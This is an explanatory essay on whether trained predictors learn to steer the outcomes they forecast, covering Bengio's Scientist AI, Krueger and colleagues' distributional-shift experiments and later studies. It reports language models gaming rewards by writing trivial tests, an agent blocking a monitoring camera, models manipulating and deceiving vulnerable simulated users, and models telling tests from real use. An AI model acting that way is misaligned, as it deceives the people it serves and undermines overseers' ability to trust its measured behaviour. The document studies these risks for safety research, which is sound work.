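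No real training run will reach a loss of zero, so the argument must also cover imperfect predictors. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and therefore less probable. Ten extra bits of instructions divide its prior probability by 1,024, and computation used for a secret plan can't be used to make accurate predictions. This argument is strongest against elaborate plans. A simple aim such as long-run accuracy might need few extra bits, and on a fixed dataset it leads to the same forecasts as honesty.

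In the newer paper, a component called the Explainer proposes written statements that could account for the data. The Predictor gives each statement a probability and combines them into its answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous goal would either appear in those statements, where people could read it, or cause a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, which the bound covers. They concede that a network might have beliefs that are never put into words. The only protection against an unstated goal of this kind is that R_shell and C_bad are small.

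Lu and Bengio (2026) make the stronger claim in *AI Safety* that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence. If "incentive" means a reward during training, the design does this by definition. But whether the finished predictor lacks such aims depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Lu and Bengio still recommend surrounding the Predictor with independent checks, monitoring and limits on access.

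### From one training run to the next

Some critics doubt that a system trained only on existing records could learn causes. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 proposal, argues that correlations cannot identify the correct causal model without assumptions or experiments, and that developers who let their systems explore will stay ahead. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects. Bengio answered in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, and that people could build a system around it to choose informative experiments. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, reports the more practical objection that the leading companies are advancing so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

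Developers have to retrain the Predictor on new data if it is to learn from new experiments or keep up with events. Once people have used it, some of those data will reflect its influence. Bengio and colleagues bar the observed consequences of an answer from the current training run, but developers may add them to a larger dataset for a later run. This recreates, between versions, the kind of loop that Kulveit and colleagues described for language models. The theorem covers one run on one fixed dataset, so it does not establish what happens over a series of runs.

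Part of the protection carries over to the second run. Its dataset is also fixed before training starts, so training cannot reward the new predictor for changing the data. The old predictor gets no reward either, because its training is over. If developers also record what the old predictor published, the new one can learn how publication affected the outcomes. In the fundraising example, a published forecast of 0.4 leads to success in half of the drives. A model trained only on the results would estimate that such drives have a 50 percent chance without a published forecast, while one also trained on the forecasts could learn that publishing them had contributed.

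But the wider safety argument, which includes the theorem, also assumes that nobody arranged the data to produce a particular effect. In the first training run, this assumption concerns the people who collected the records. In the second, it also concerns the first predictor, because its answers affected what people wrote, measured and tried. A predictor with a hidden aim could have shaped the data its successor learns from. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training signal doesn't reward attempts to manipulate future data. This is a good reason not to expect training to produce such attempts, but an aim that arose by accident could still spread to later versions through the data. If the assumptions held in every run, and each run carried a risk of at most one in a million, the risk over 20 runs would be at most one in 50,000.

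Retraining can also entrench a choice without any hidden aim. If the scaffold publishes 0.10 for every bank like the one in the example, about a tenth of them will have runs. The next dataset will then confirm the forecast and contain little evidence about what would have happened after a forecast of 0.98. That is harmless here, but the data would confirm a badly chosen fixed point in the same way.

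The operators themselves could bring back the incentive to steer through outer-loop selection, which means choosing among trained models by how well they later perform. Suppose they train two predictors by the rules, release both, and keep the one with the lower error. In the fundraising example, if one predictor publishes 0.6 and the other exaggerates by publishing 1, the second would have the lower error about 97 percent of the time after 400 drives each. The selection would favor steering even though neither training run rewarded it.

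Bengio and colleagues exclude this too. Their description of consequence-invariant training rules out using deployment outcomes to select future predictors. But the formal condition covers only the updates within a training process, and a company could break the broader rule without noticing. Managers who keep last year's most successful training method are selecting on deployment outcomes, and so are customers who cancel the less accurate service. A company can avoid some of this by comparing its models on records from before it released either one. On past drives, 60 percent of which succeeded, a constant forecast of 1 scores worse than a constant forecast of 0.6.

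## Does training reward a learner for the shifts it causes?

Outer-loop selection can favor steering even when no training run rewards it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection on small artificial tasks where a learner could improve its score by changing its own future data. They checked which training methods led the learner to do so.

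Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's outputs change the distribution of its input data. The shift can be harmless or even the purpose of the system. A program that warns drivers of collisions makes crashes rarer in its own data, which is what its designers want.

### Present, revealed and pursued

In their terminology, an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behavior more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

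Suppose a news site measures its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others. There is then an incentive to drive away the unpredictable readers. If training adjusts the recommender to each click separately, the incentive may stay hidden, because no update accounts for who visits the site next month. If the company also compares several recommenders after a month and keeps the most accurate, the comparison can reveal the incentive. The recommender might still not drive readers away, for example because it is too hard to work out which articles make them leave.

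These distinctions explain part of the disagreement between the views above. Training a language model on stored text creates no incentive to change that text. The fundraising example does contain such an incentive, but it stays hidden from a forecaster who repeatedly fits the latest success rate. Even when the incentive is hidden, a learner may still shift its data by accident.

### A bad forecast that makes the next one easier

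The simplest test has no inputs. At each step, the learner forecasts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of 0, and y₂ always has a variance of 1. If the learner's previous forecast of y₂ was above 0.5, y₁ is 0. Otherwise, y₁ has a variance of σ².

The most accurate forecast is always 0 for both numbers. But a learner that keeps forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ removes all the randomness from y₁.

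| Forecasts of y₁ and y₂ | Expected error on y₁ | Expected error on y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | σ² | 1 | 1 + σ² |
| 0 and just above 0.5 | 0 | about 1.25 | about 1.25 |

Steering adds about 0.25 per step and removes σ², so it lowers the total when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the total falls from 2 to about 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent does not find this solution because the gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on the next y₁. The slope of the error on y₂ is on average twice the forecast, so the updates pull a forecast of 0.5 back toward 0. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners trained this way almost never acted on the incentive.

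Adding population-based training, which developers use to tune the settings of a training run, changed the result. This method trains many learners in parallel and scores them every T steps. It then replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In this experiment, the score was the loss on the last step of each interval. Nobody changed the loss or told the learners to look ahead, but in large populations the forecast of y₂ often rose above 0.5.

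Chance alone can start this. Suppose that after each step a learner moves its forecast of y₂ a fixed fraction of the way toward the number it has just seen. With a fraction of 2 percent, the forecast stays near 0 and exceeds 0.5 about once in three million steps. With a fraction of 20 percent, it exceeds 0.5 about 7 percent of the time. A learner whose forecast has just risen above 0.5 has no error on y₁ at the next step, so it is more likely to be among the best, and its copies start with a similar forecast. Gradient descent then pulls the copies' forecasts back toward 0 until the next round of copying. This fits Krueger and colleagues' results. As they expected, failures were more common when the intervals between rounds of copying were short and when the population was large enough to contain unusual learners.

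Krueger and colleagues deliberately made steering very easy to find in this test. The learner only has to move one number by half a unit. In a harder task, a learner might not steer because it lacked the ability, so the result would be weak evidence about whether training had revealed the incentive.

### A game against one's own last move

The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner's opponent is its own previous move, and it earns these rewards:

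| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects loses half a point per round. Cooperation is the better long-run policy, but it counts as a failure in this test because Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current reward. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its position later, as a predictor does when it steers.

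The basic learner used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Because the learner was trained only on the current round's reward, it learned to defect. With population-based training, many learners cooperated instead, again mostly in large populations with short intervals.

Learners cooperated even when T was 1, meaning that the outer selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward. So the outer selection looking further ahead than the learner can't explain all of the cooperation. When T is 1, selection can favor cooperation through a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −1/2.

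Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 in its first round, so selection replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. Under the same rules, both defectors would then earn −1/2 and the three cooperators 0, so selection would start replacing defectors with cooperators. If no other learner switches, all five would be cooperating again by the sixth round.

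To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and rewarded the sum of the last T rounds. Learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but population-based training can also reveal it without one.

### Cooperation without selection or foresight

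Correlation can even produce cooperation in a single learner with no outer selection. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the one with the highest estimate. They set it to ignore future rewards, so each estimate was just the average reward that had followed that action. It chose an action at random 10 percent of the time.

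If the learner's previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that tends to repeat its last move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperation then has the higher average, even though defecting earns more in every round.

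The learner doesn't settle into steady cooperation. After cooperating for a while, it will sometimes defect at random, earn 1/2, and raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher than the one for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly and earns −1/2, which lowers the estimate again. In 10 of 30 runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the learner cooperated most of the time. In the other 20, it always defected apart from its random moves, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

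Krueger and colleagues got the learner to keep cooperating by giving it one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −1/2 and setting the starting state to cooperation. Without such a start, every learner ended up defecting. The cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they had no proof that it would last forever.

Economists have found a related effect when two Q-learners play against each other. It interests them because pricing programs might keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a "spontaneous coupling", in which separate learners' estimates tend to move together and so sustain cooperation. In the simulations in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), lowering the weight on future rewards from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation over part of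 the range of payoffs, which gives some support to short-sightedness as a remedy. The paper's subtitle, *Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall*, also suggests caution about the 50,000-step runs, since cooperation that lasts a long time in a simulation may still be temporary.

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) cites work that attributes much of the cooperation between pricing programs to schedules that gradually reduce random moves. On that account, what looks like a strategy of reward and punishment may be an artifact of the learning process. The Q-learner in the 2020 test is a clear example. It had no way to represent a later reward, so it could not plan for one, yet it still behaved in the way its designers had tried to prevent by making it short-sighted.

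### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the reader will choose, and the site puts one article at the top. Readers become more loyal to the site if the top article interests them and less loyal if it doesn't. When a reader sees an article, that reader and others of the same type also become more interested in its topic. The recommender can therefore affect who visits and what they like.

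Shifts happen in this model whatever the training method, so the researchers tested whether outer selection would increase them. In each of 20 trials, they trained 20 recommenders, either separately or with selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Typically a single type of reader dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

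Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like and would probably change them faster anyway. Recommenders trained with selection had caused larger shifts than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, but smaller shifts when accuracy was low. The researchers concluded that only relatively good predictors could exploit the incentive that selection revealed.

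The model leaves out most of what determines whether people read a news site, and its result depended on the settings. The result held when the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. Krueger and colleagues suggest that interests have to change gradually because these changes force the recommender to relearn its predictions.

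### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

In the forecasting test, a learner that forecasts above 0.5 for y₂ still incurs the 0.25 in error, but the learner that replaces it gets the easier y₁. Because selection compares learners with one another, the first learner has raised its own error and lowered a rival's. Hudson's joint scoring of forecasters relies on a similar effect.

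Context swapping reduced steering in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without outer selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also eliminated the runs in which the Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

The method failed on the simulated news site. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn more slowly. All 20 copies of the site started with the same readers but drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for this environment and ran the experiment for completeness.

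A company could reassign readers to different versions of its recommender each day, so that no version kept the readers it had influenced. But this method assumes that the versions don't affect each other's readers, and readers talk to each other and share articles. A forecaster of national elections couldn't reassign populations this way, because it has only one country.

### Testing a language model

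The unit tests evaluate training methods on learners that start with almost no knowledge. In 2023, Krueger proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on pretrained language models. Pretraining on stored text should produce a consequence-blind model, but Krueger thought this assumption was worth checking.

Giving the model its goal is difficult. A researcher could explain the game in a prompt and ask the model to maximize only the current reward, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. Krueger preferred to fine-tune the model on the game with a method that rewards only the current round. If the model still cooperated, Krueger would consider this fairly strong evidence that the model was malign and advise extreme caution even in running further tests.

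The fine-tuning method would first have to pass the test with a simple learner. Otherwise, cooperation might come from the method, as it did with Q-learning, rather than from what the model had learned in pretraining.

A language model might also cooperate because it is imitating people. Its training text contains many stories and essays in which people cooperate for a later benefit. As janus points out, even a consequence-blind model can show power-seeking behavior if it has learned to predict agents that seek power. One commenter on Krueger's proposal saw this as a central obstacle, because nobody had a good way to tell a model's own behavior from behavior it was simulating. The commenter suggested checking whether a surprisingly wide range of prompts led to the same behavior. Another suggestion was to present the game in a form unlike anything in the training text, perhaps in an invented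 language.

Varying the payoffs could help too. In the original game, cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues also ran versions with no immediate loss or with an immediate gain, to separate a real bias toward the long-run payoff from noise. For a language model, it would be useful to increase the loss instead. If cooperating lost 1.5 points immediately and still gained only one in the next round, it would be worse in the long run as well. A model that cooperates out of habit would probably continue, while one that cooperates to get later rewards would stop. But a model imitating a shrewd player would also stop, so this test could rule out only one kind of imitation.

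Krueger also noted that the paper describing the test is probably in the models' training data. A capable model with a hidden aim might recognize such a simple game and defect to pass. Krueger therefore wanted to run the test before models could recognize it, and thought that later versions might need more complicated environments.

Evan Hubinger has published code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a full replication of the 2020 experiments or run the proposed test on a language model. The experiment closest in design is in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, where Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximize its payoff in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and afterward gave more selfish answers in other tests of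 social preferences. But the opponent was not the model's own earlier move, and the training did not try to make the model ignore future rewards. Research on performative prediction has mostly studied other questions. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, for example, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study how well retraining keeps up with data that change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons, but do not ask whether training rewards a model for causing the change.

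### Language models that shape their own later tasks

Other experiments have tested this question with language models in different tasks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then write a program, which they scored on those tests. They rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem, so the model could make the programming step easier by writing correct but trivial tests.

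Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, and here it taught the model to write easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. The model's programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. When Farquhar and colleagues credited each step only with its own reward, the model did not learn to write easy tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the separate tests. Models tried easy tests under both methods, so the difference came from what training reinforced.

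They found the same pattern for record tampering in a small grid world. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, but an agent that considered only its next reward did not. This second agent needed guidance about which moves were useful in order to do the intended task. When the guidance was poor, it failed at the task but still did not block the camera.

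This guidance can bring the incentive back. In a third task, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries hinted at nationality through their tone, making an English applicant's finances sound worse than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. Short-sighted training prevented this when another language model judged the summary by reading it. But when Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by whether a frozen copy of the decision maker then reached the right decision, the hints returned. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but the score for writing the summary now depended on the decision that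 followed.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. The models were trained to win approval rather than to forecast accurately, so this is not evidence that a predictor would make people more predictable. But it shows that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to influence the users whose reactions determine its reward, even when no one asks it to.

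## What a forecaster needs in order to change the data

Training can reward steering only if the learner sometimes steers, and how much ability that takes depends on how the steering arises. In steering by selection, developers or customers keep the forecasters whose outputs happened to make later data easier to predict. These forecasters don't need a model of how their outputs affect the data. In steering by planning, a forecaster predicts how its outputs will affect the data and chooses them for that effect.

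### Selection without understanding

Suppose a group of charities runs 100 forecasting programs. Each program publishes the same number, somewhere from 0.5 to 1, for every fundraising drive assigned to it. The programs contain no information about donors. Every year the charities replace the ten least accurate programs with copies of the ten most accurate. Because donors prefer to give to drives they expect to succeed, programs with high numbers tend to have low errors, and after enough years nearly all the published forecasts are close to 1.

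Reducing error by changing the data requires only that programs differ, that their forecasts affect later data, and that programs are selected by their error on those data. All three conditions are necessary. If every program published 0.6, the charities would have no basis for choosing among them. If donors never saw the forecasts, or if the charities compared the programs on records of old drives, they would choose the most accurate program.

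Selection cannot favor a behavior that none of the programs shows. A program may publish a high number by chance, but chance is very unlikely to lead it to persuade a local newspaper to cover the drive and then raise its forecast on the day the article appears. Selection could produce this scheme only if each added step lowered the error. A planner can combine the steps before any of them has lowered the error.

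### How the payoff grows with influence

Let the probability of an event be a + bp, where p is the published forecast and b is the strength of its influence. To compare different strengths, set a = 0.6(1 − b), so that 0.6 is always a self-consistent forecast. The expected squared error is then

0.24 − 0.2b(p − 0.6) + (1 − 2b)(p − 0.6)²

When the forecaster exaggerates, the middle term lowers the expected error, and the last term raises it as long as b is below 0.5. For b up to about 0.44, the best-scoring forecast is 0.6 + 0.1b/(1 − 2b), which lowers the expected error by 0.01b²/(1 − 2b). For larger b, the best-scoring forecast is 1.

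| Influence, b | Best-scoring forecast | True probability | Reduction in expected error | Cases needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.0001 | 5.6 million |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.002 | 30,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.008 | 5,500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 420 |
| Forecaster can cause the event itself | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |

The last column compares a forecaster who publishes 0.6 with one who publishes the best-scoring forecast. It shows roughly how many separate cases each would need for the second forecaster to have the lower average error 98 percent of the time.

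Increasing the strength of the influence fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, makes the gain about 320 times as large. In the bottom row, the forecaster has its own money. It forecasts 1, pays whatever the drive still lacks, and has zero error even if no donor reads the forecast. It could also reach zero error by forecasting 0 and sabotaging the drive.

Weak influence protects well against selection for steering, because selection would need millions of cases to pick out the steering forecaster at b = 0.1. A planner could calculate the best forecast without any trials, but only if it knew b. Oesterheld and colleagues assume in their model that the expert knows how outcomes respond to its forecasts. Publishing 1 instead of 0.6 reduces expected error only when b is above 0.4. A forecaster that estimates b at 0.5 will therefore publish 1, and if b is really 0.1, its expected error will rise from 0.24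 to 0.36.

### What planning adds

A forecaster that steers by planning needs some version of each of the following:

- a causal model of how its outputs affect later data
- a way to recognize its own outputs in those data
- a horizon beyond the current forecast, if the benefit comes later
- a means of acting, which may be only a forecast that people read
- coordination across separate queries or copies, if one output has too little effect alone
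- a goal that makes the effort worthwhile

A forecaster cannot steer events without some means of acting on them, and this is the requirement that operators control most directly. Publishing the forecaster's answers gives it the influence described in the table's upper rows, and access to money, email or the official records can bring it close to the bottom row. Operators can withhold such access, although agents have sometimes gotten around their limits, as the next section describes.

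The other requirements depend more on the model. Researchers measured several of the relevant abilities in language models in 2025 and 2026.

### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

A forecaster without a causal model might notice that drives with confident forecasts succeed more often. It couldn't tell whether the forecasts help the drives succeed or whether easy drives get more confident forecasts, so it would have no reason to publish a higher forecast.

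Pretraining on stored text never shows a model what its outputs cause. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small language model with 7 billion parameters predicted the results of actions in two text-based simulations. Training on the true results raised its accuracy from 46 to 57 percent in a simulation of household chores and from 37 to 72 percent in one of science experiments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports higher accuracy on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. When the agent stated a prediction of the computer's response, it was right 69.9 percent of the time before special training and 78.3 percent after.

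These scores may overstate how well a model could predict its influence on people, because simulated kitchens and command lines respond immediately and by fixed rules. Donors take weeks to respond, and they also react to the news, the economy and each other.

Better prediction also did little to improve action. Che and colleagues trained another copy of their model on real results taken from the wrong steps. In the household world, only 27 percent of its predictions were correct, which was worse than before training. But it completed 35 percent of the chores on a single attempt, compared with 37 percent for the copy trained on the true results and 11 percent for the original model. A copy rewarded by coin flip completed 30 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than knowledge of the world. The trained copies considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops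 less often. The agent in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, however, did seem to use its predictions, since it simulated the result of a command in its written reasoning and dropped plans that would fail.

A planner must also judge its chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan found that all the models tested were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came from errors in those estimates. A forecaster with the same overconfidence would try to change the data in some cases where the attempt increased its prediction error.

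### Recognizing one's own outputs

A forecaster has to know which outputs are its own to learn what they do. Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model to a person whose only sensory input is a stream from dozens of security cameras. She could find herself by knowing her hair color, or by waving a hand and looking for the screen on which somebody waves. If she could do neither, she wouldn't know which events she had caused. A forecaster wouldn't need to recognize its own outputs if a log put its name on each forecast, so recognition matters most where data arrive without labels, as web text usually does.

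Studies disagree on whether language models can recognize their own writing. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, list *Know Thyself?* (2025), which tested ten models, among the studies in which models struggled to beat chance. They tested up to 21 models and traced much of the disagreement to the format of the test. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared inside a user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

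Models also tended to identify whichever text they judged better as their own. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker writer, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. This reflects a preference for good writing more than a memory of authorship. When St. Amand and colleagues adjusted for this preference, most models still did somewhat better than chance at picking their own text from a pair. Training three smaller models to recognize their own text in one format generally helped them do so in others, so developers could accidentally create or strengthen this ability.

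Models may also react to their own text without reporting it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Each of five chat models had a narrower spread when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama with only pretraining did not show the effect, which fits the view that pretraining gives a model no reason to recognize its own outputs and that later training changes this.

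In these tests, the model's input included its own text, unaltered. If a forecast leads a newspaper to write an article and the article persuades people to donate, the forecaster would have to recognize its influence in donation figures that contain none of its words.

### Looking ahead and remembering

In the fundraising example, the forecast affects the event it is scored on, so a forecaster can gain by exaggerating even if it cares only about that event. The forecaster needs to care about later scores when it has to accept a worse score now to make later questions easier. A planner that cared only about its current score would not make that sacrifice, but selection could still favor forecasters that happened to make it, as in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

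A plan that runs over several sessions also requires a record of what the forecaster has done. Designers decide whether an agent has one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that five agents kept no memory between sessions and others kept some. In Cline, for example, the model writes lasting instructions for itself. Without memory, each session starts over unless the agent can leave notes for itself elsewhere, such as in a file or on a web page.

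Current agents are much better at storing information than at acting on it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on tasks in which later sessions depended on earlier ones, such as buying a camera and then a lens that fits it. Systems with nearly perfect scores on older recall tests did badly. Across 13 combinations of models and memory systems, the average success rate ranged from 9 to 20 percent. No combination completed any of the group travel plans, in which each new traveler's wishes referred to earlier travelers' choices.

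*Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on helping simulated customers who came back after some time, and found a more specific weakness. The agents often assumed that a customer's situation hadn't changed since the last session instead of checking. A forecaster with this habit might keep promoting a drive that had already reached its target. The best of five models completed 78 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48 percent all three times. Most of the models in both studies were small or came out in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of December 2026.

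### Acting together

Suppose ten copies of a forecaster each publish a forecast for the same drive, and donors respond to the average with a strength of 0.5. A copy that exaggerates alone has an influence of only 0.05 and can reduce its expected error by at most about 0.00003. If all ten publish 1, each reduces its error by 0.04, to 0.20. But any one copy could then lower its own error to about 0.17 by publishing 0.81, because the other nine would keep the drive's chances high. The joint exaggeration is therefore stable only if the copies are each trying to minimize their combined error or can count on all making the same choice.

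Copies of one model often make the same choice without communicating. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions where the aim was to pick the same option as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people or better, though they did worse where the obvious choice depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more often because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

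Nobody could gain by deviating in those questions, so the questions test only whether models can settle on the same answer. Ten forecasters would also have to avoid publishing 0.81, even though each could gain by doing so. When a company selects between whole models, a model's copies don't need to coordinate, because any habit in its parameters appears in every copy.

### Telling a test from real use

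Suppose half of a forecaster's questions are old ones used as tests, each with a fixed 60 percent chance of success, and the other half are live drives with b = 0.5. If the forecaster can tell them apart, it will publish 0.6 on the tests and 1 on the live drives, for an average gain of 0.02 per question. If it can't, the best single forecast is 0.65, and the average gain falls to 0.00125. Making tests look like real use therefore removes most of the incentive to influence outcomes, and it also gives better evidence about the forecaster.

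Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, since a model that hid its ability would score too low.

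Smaller models rely heavily on a prompt's format and style to tell tests from real requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Kumar and colleagues tested 37 models whose parameters are public, and the best scored 0.71. When they put real requests into the format of a benchmark and test questions into casual language, the best score fell to 0.62, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance. A forecaster may have easier clues, though, because an agent that knows today's date can often tell whether a question has been resolved.

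### Having an ability and using it

If models used this knowledge to look good, they would behave better when they believed somebody was grading them and worse when they believed the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18 percent of the plain requests, 13 percent of those that mentioned a grader, and 12 percent of those that described the situation as real, so both introductions made the models more careful on average. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures of awareness and behavior was statistically significant, so a high score for detecting tests is little help in predicting what a model will do with the knowledge.

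Some evidence also points in the other direction. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to voice suspicions of being tested. In some cases the altered model was more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In the paper's own experiments, models were slightly more likely to exploit flaws in a task to get a better score when they reasoned for longer, but the size of the effect differed substantially between models.

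A forecaster also needs a goal that gives it a reason to use this ability to improve its score. If it aims only to state true probabilities, it would publish 0.6 even if it knew that 1 would score better. A forecaster that aims for the best score would publish 1 unless the effort or the risk of discovery outweighed the gain. At b = 0.1, almost any effort or risk would outweigh it.

Asking a model whether it would steer is an unreliable way to find out. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test, including tests of lying under pressure and of exploiting flawed tasks. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but the models did just as well, at 0.28, when they answered about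 AI agents in general. The largest models knew more about how AI assistants behave but no more about themselves. Models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent, so a model's assurance that it would not steer deserves less weight than its guess about what other models would do.

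## What forecasters do when they can act on the outcome

Human bettors have all the abilities needed to steer outcomes by planning, so they show what forecasters do when they also have the opportunity and a motive. A bet is a forecast that pays the bettor if it comes true, whether she predicted the outcome or caused it.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On February 12, 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, and nothing otherwise. The contract's price in cents is the market's forecast in percent. Anyone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange just before the window closes and push Bitcoin's price up. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs that traders were doing this.

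After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window grew by about 50 percent on Binance, the largest crypto exchange by volume. In the roughly 6 percent of windows where the bet was still close to even, so that a small push could decide it, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others. Within ten seconds of the close, about a quarter of the last price move reversed in the near-even windows, compared with a tenth in the rest. Real news about Bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect on the price.

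Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows, about 1,600, with the most lopsided late trading. Their measure of lopsidedness uses neither the contract's price nor its outcome. They chose the 10% cutoff, so it doesn't estimate how often people manipulate the price.

| | Normal windows | Windows with a large late push |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog wins a near-even bet when the push favors it | 41% | 65% |
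| Side with a 90 to 100% chance loses when the push goes against it | 1% | 34% |
| Share of windows that fall overnight | 40% | 56% |
| Share of windows that fall on weekends | 27% | 44% |

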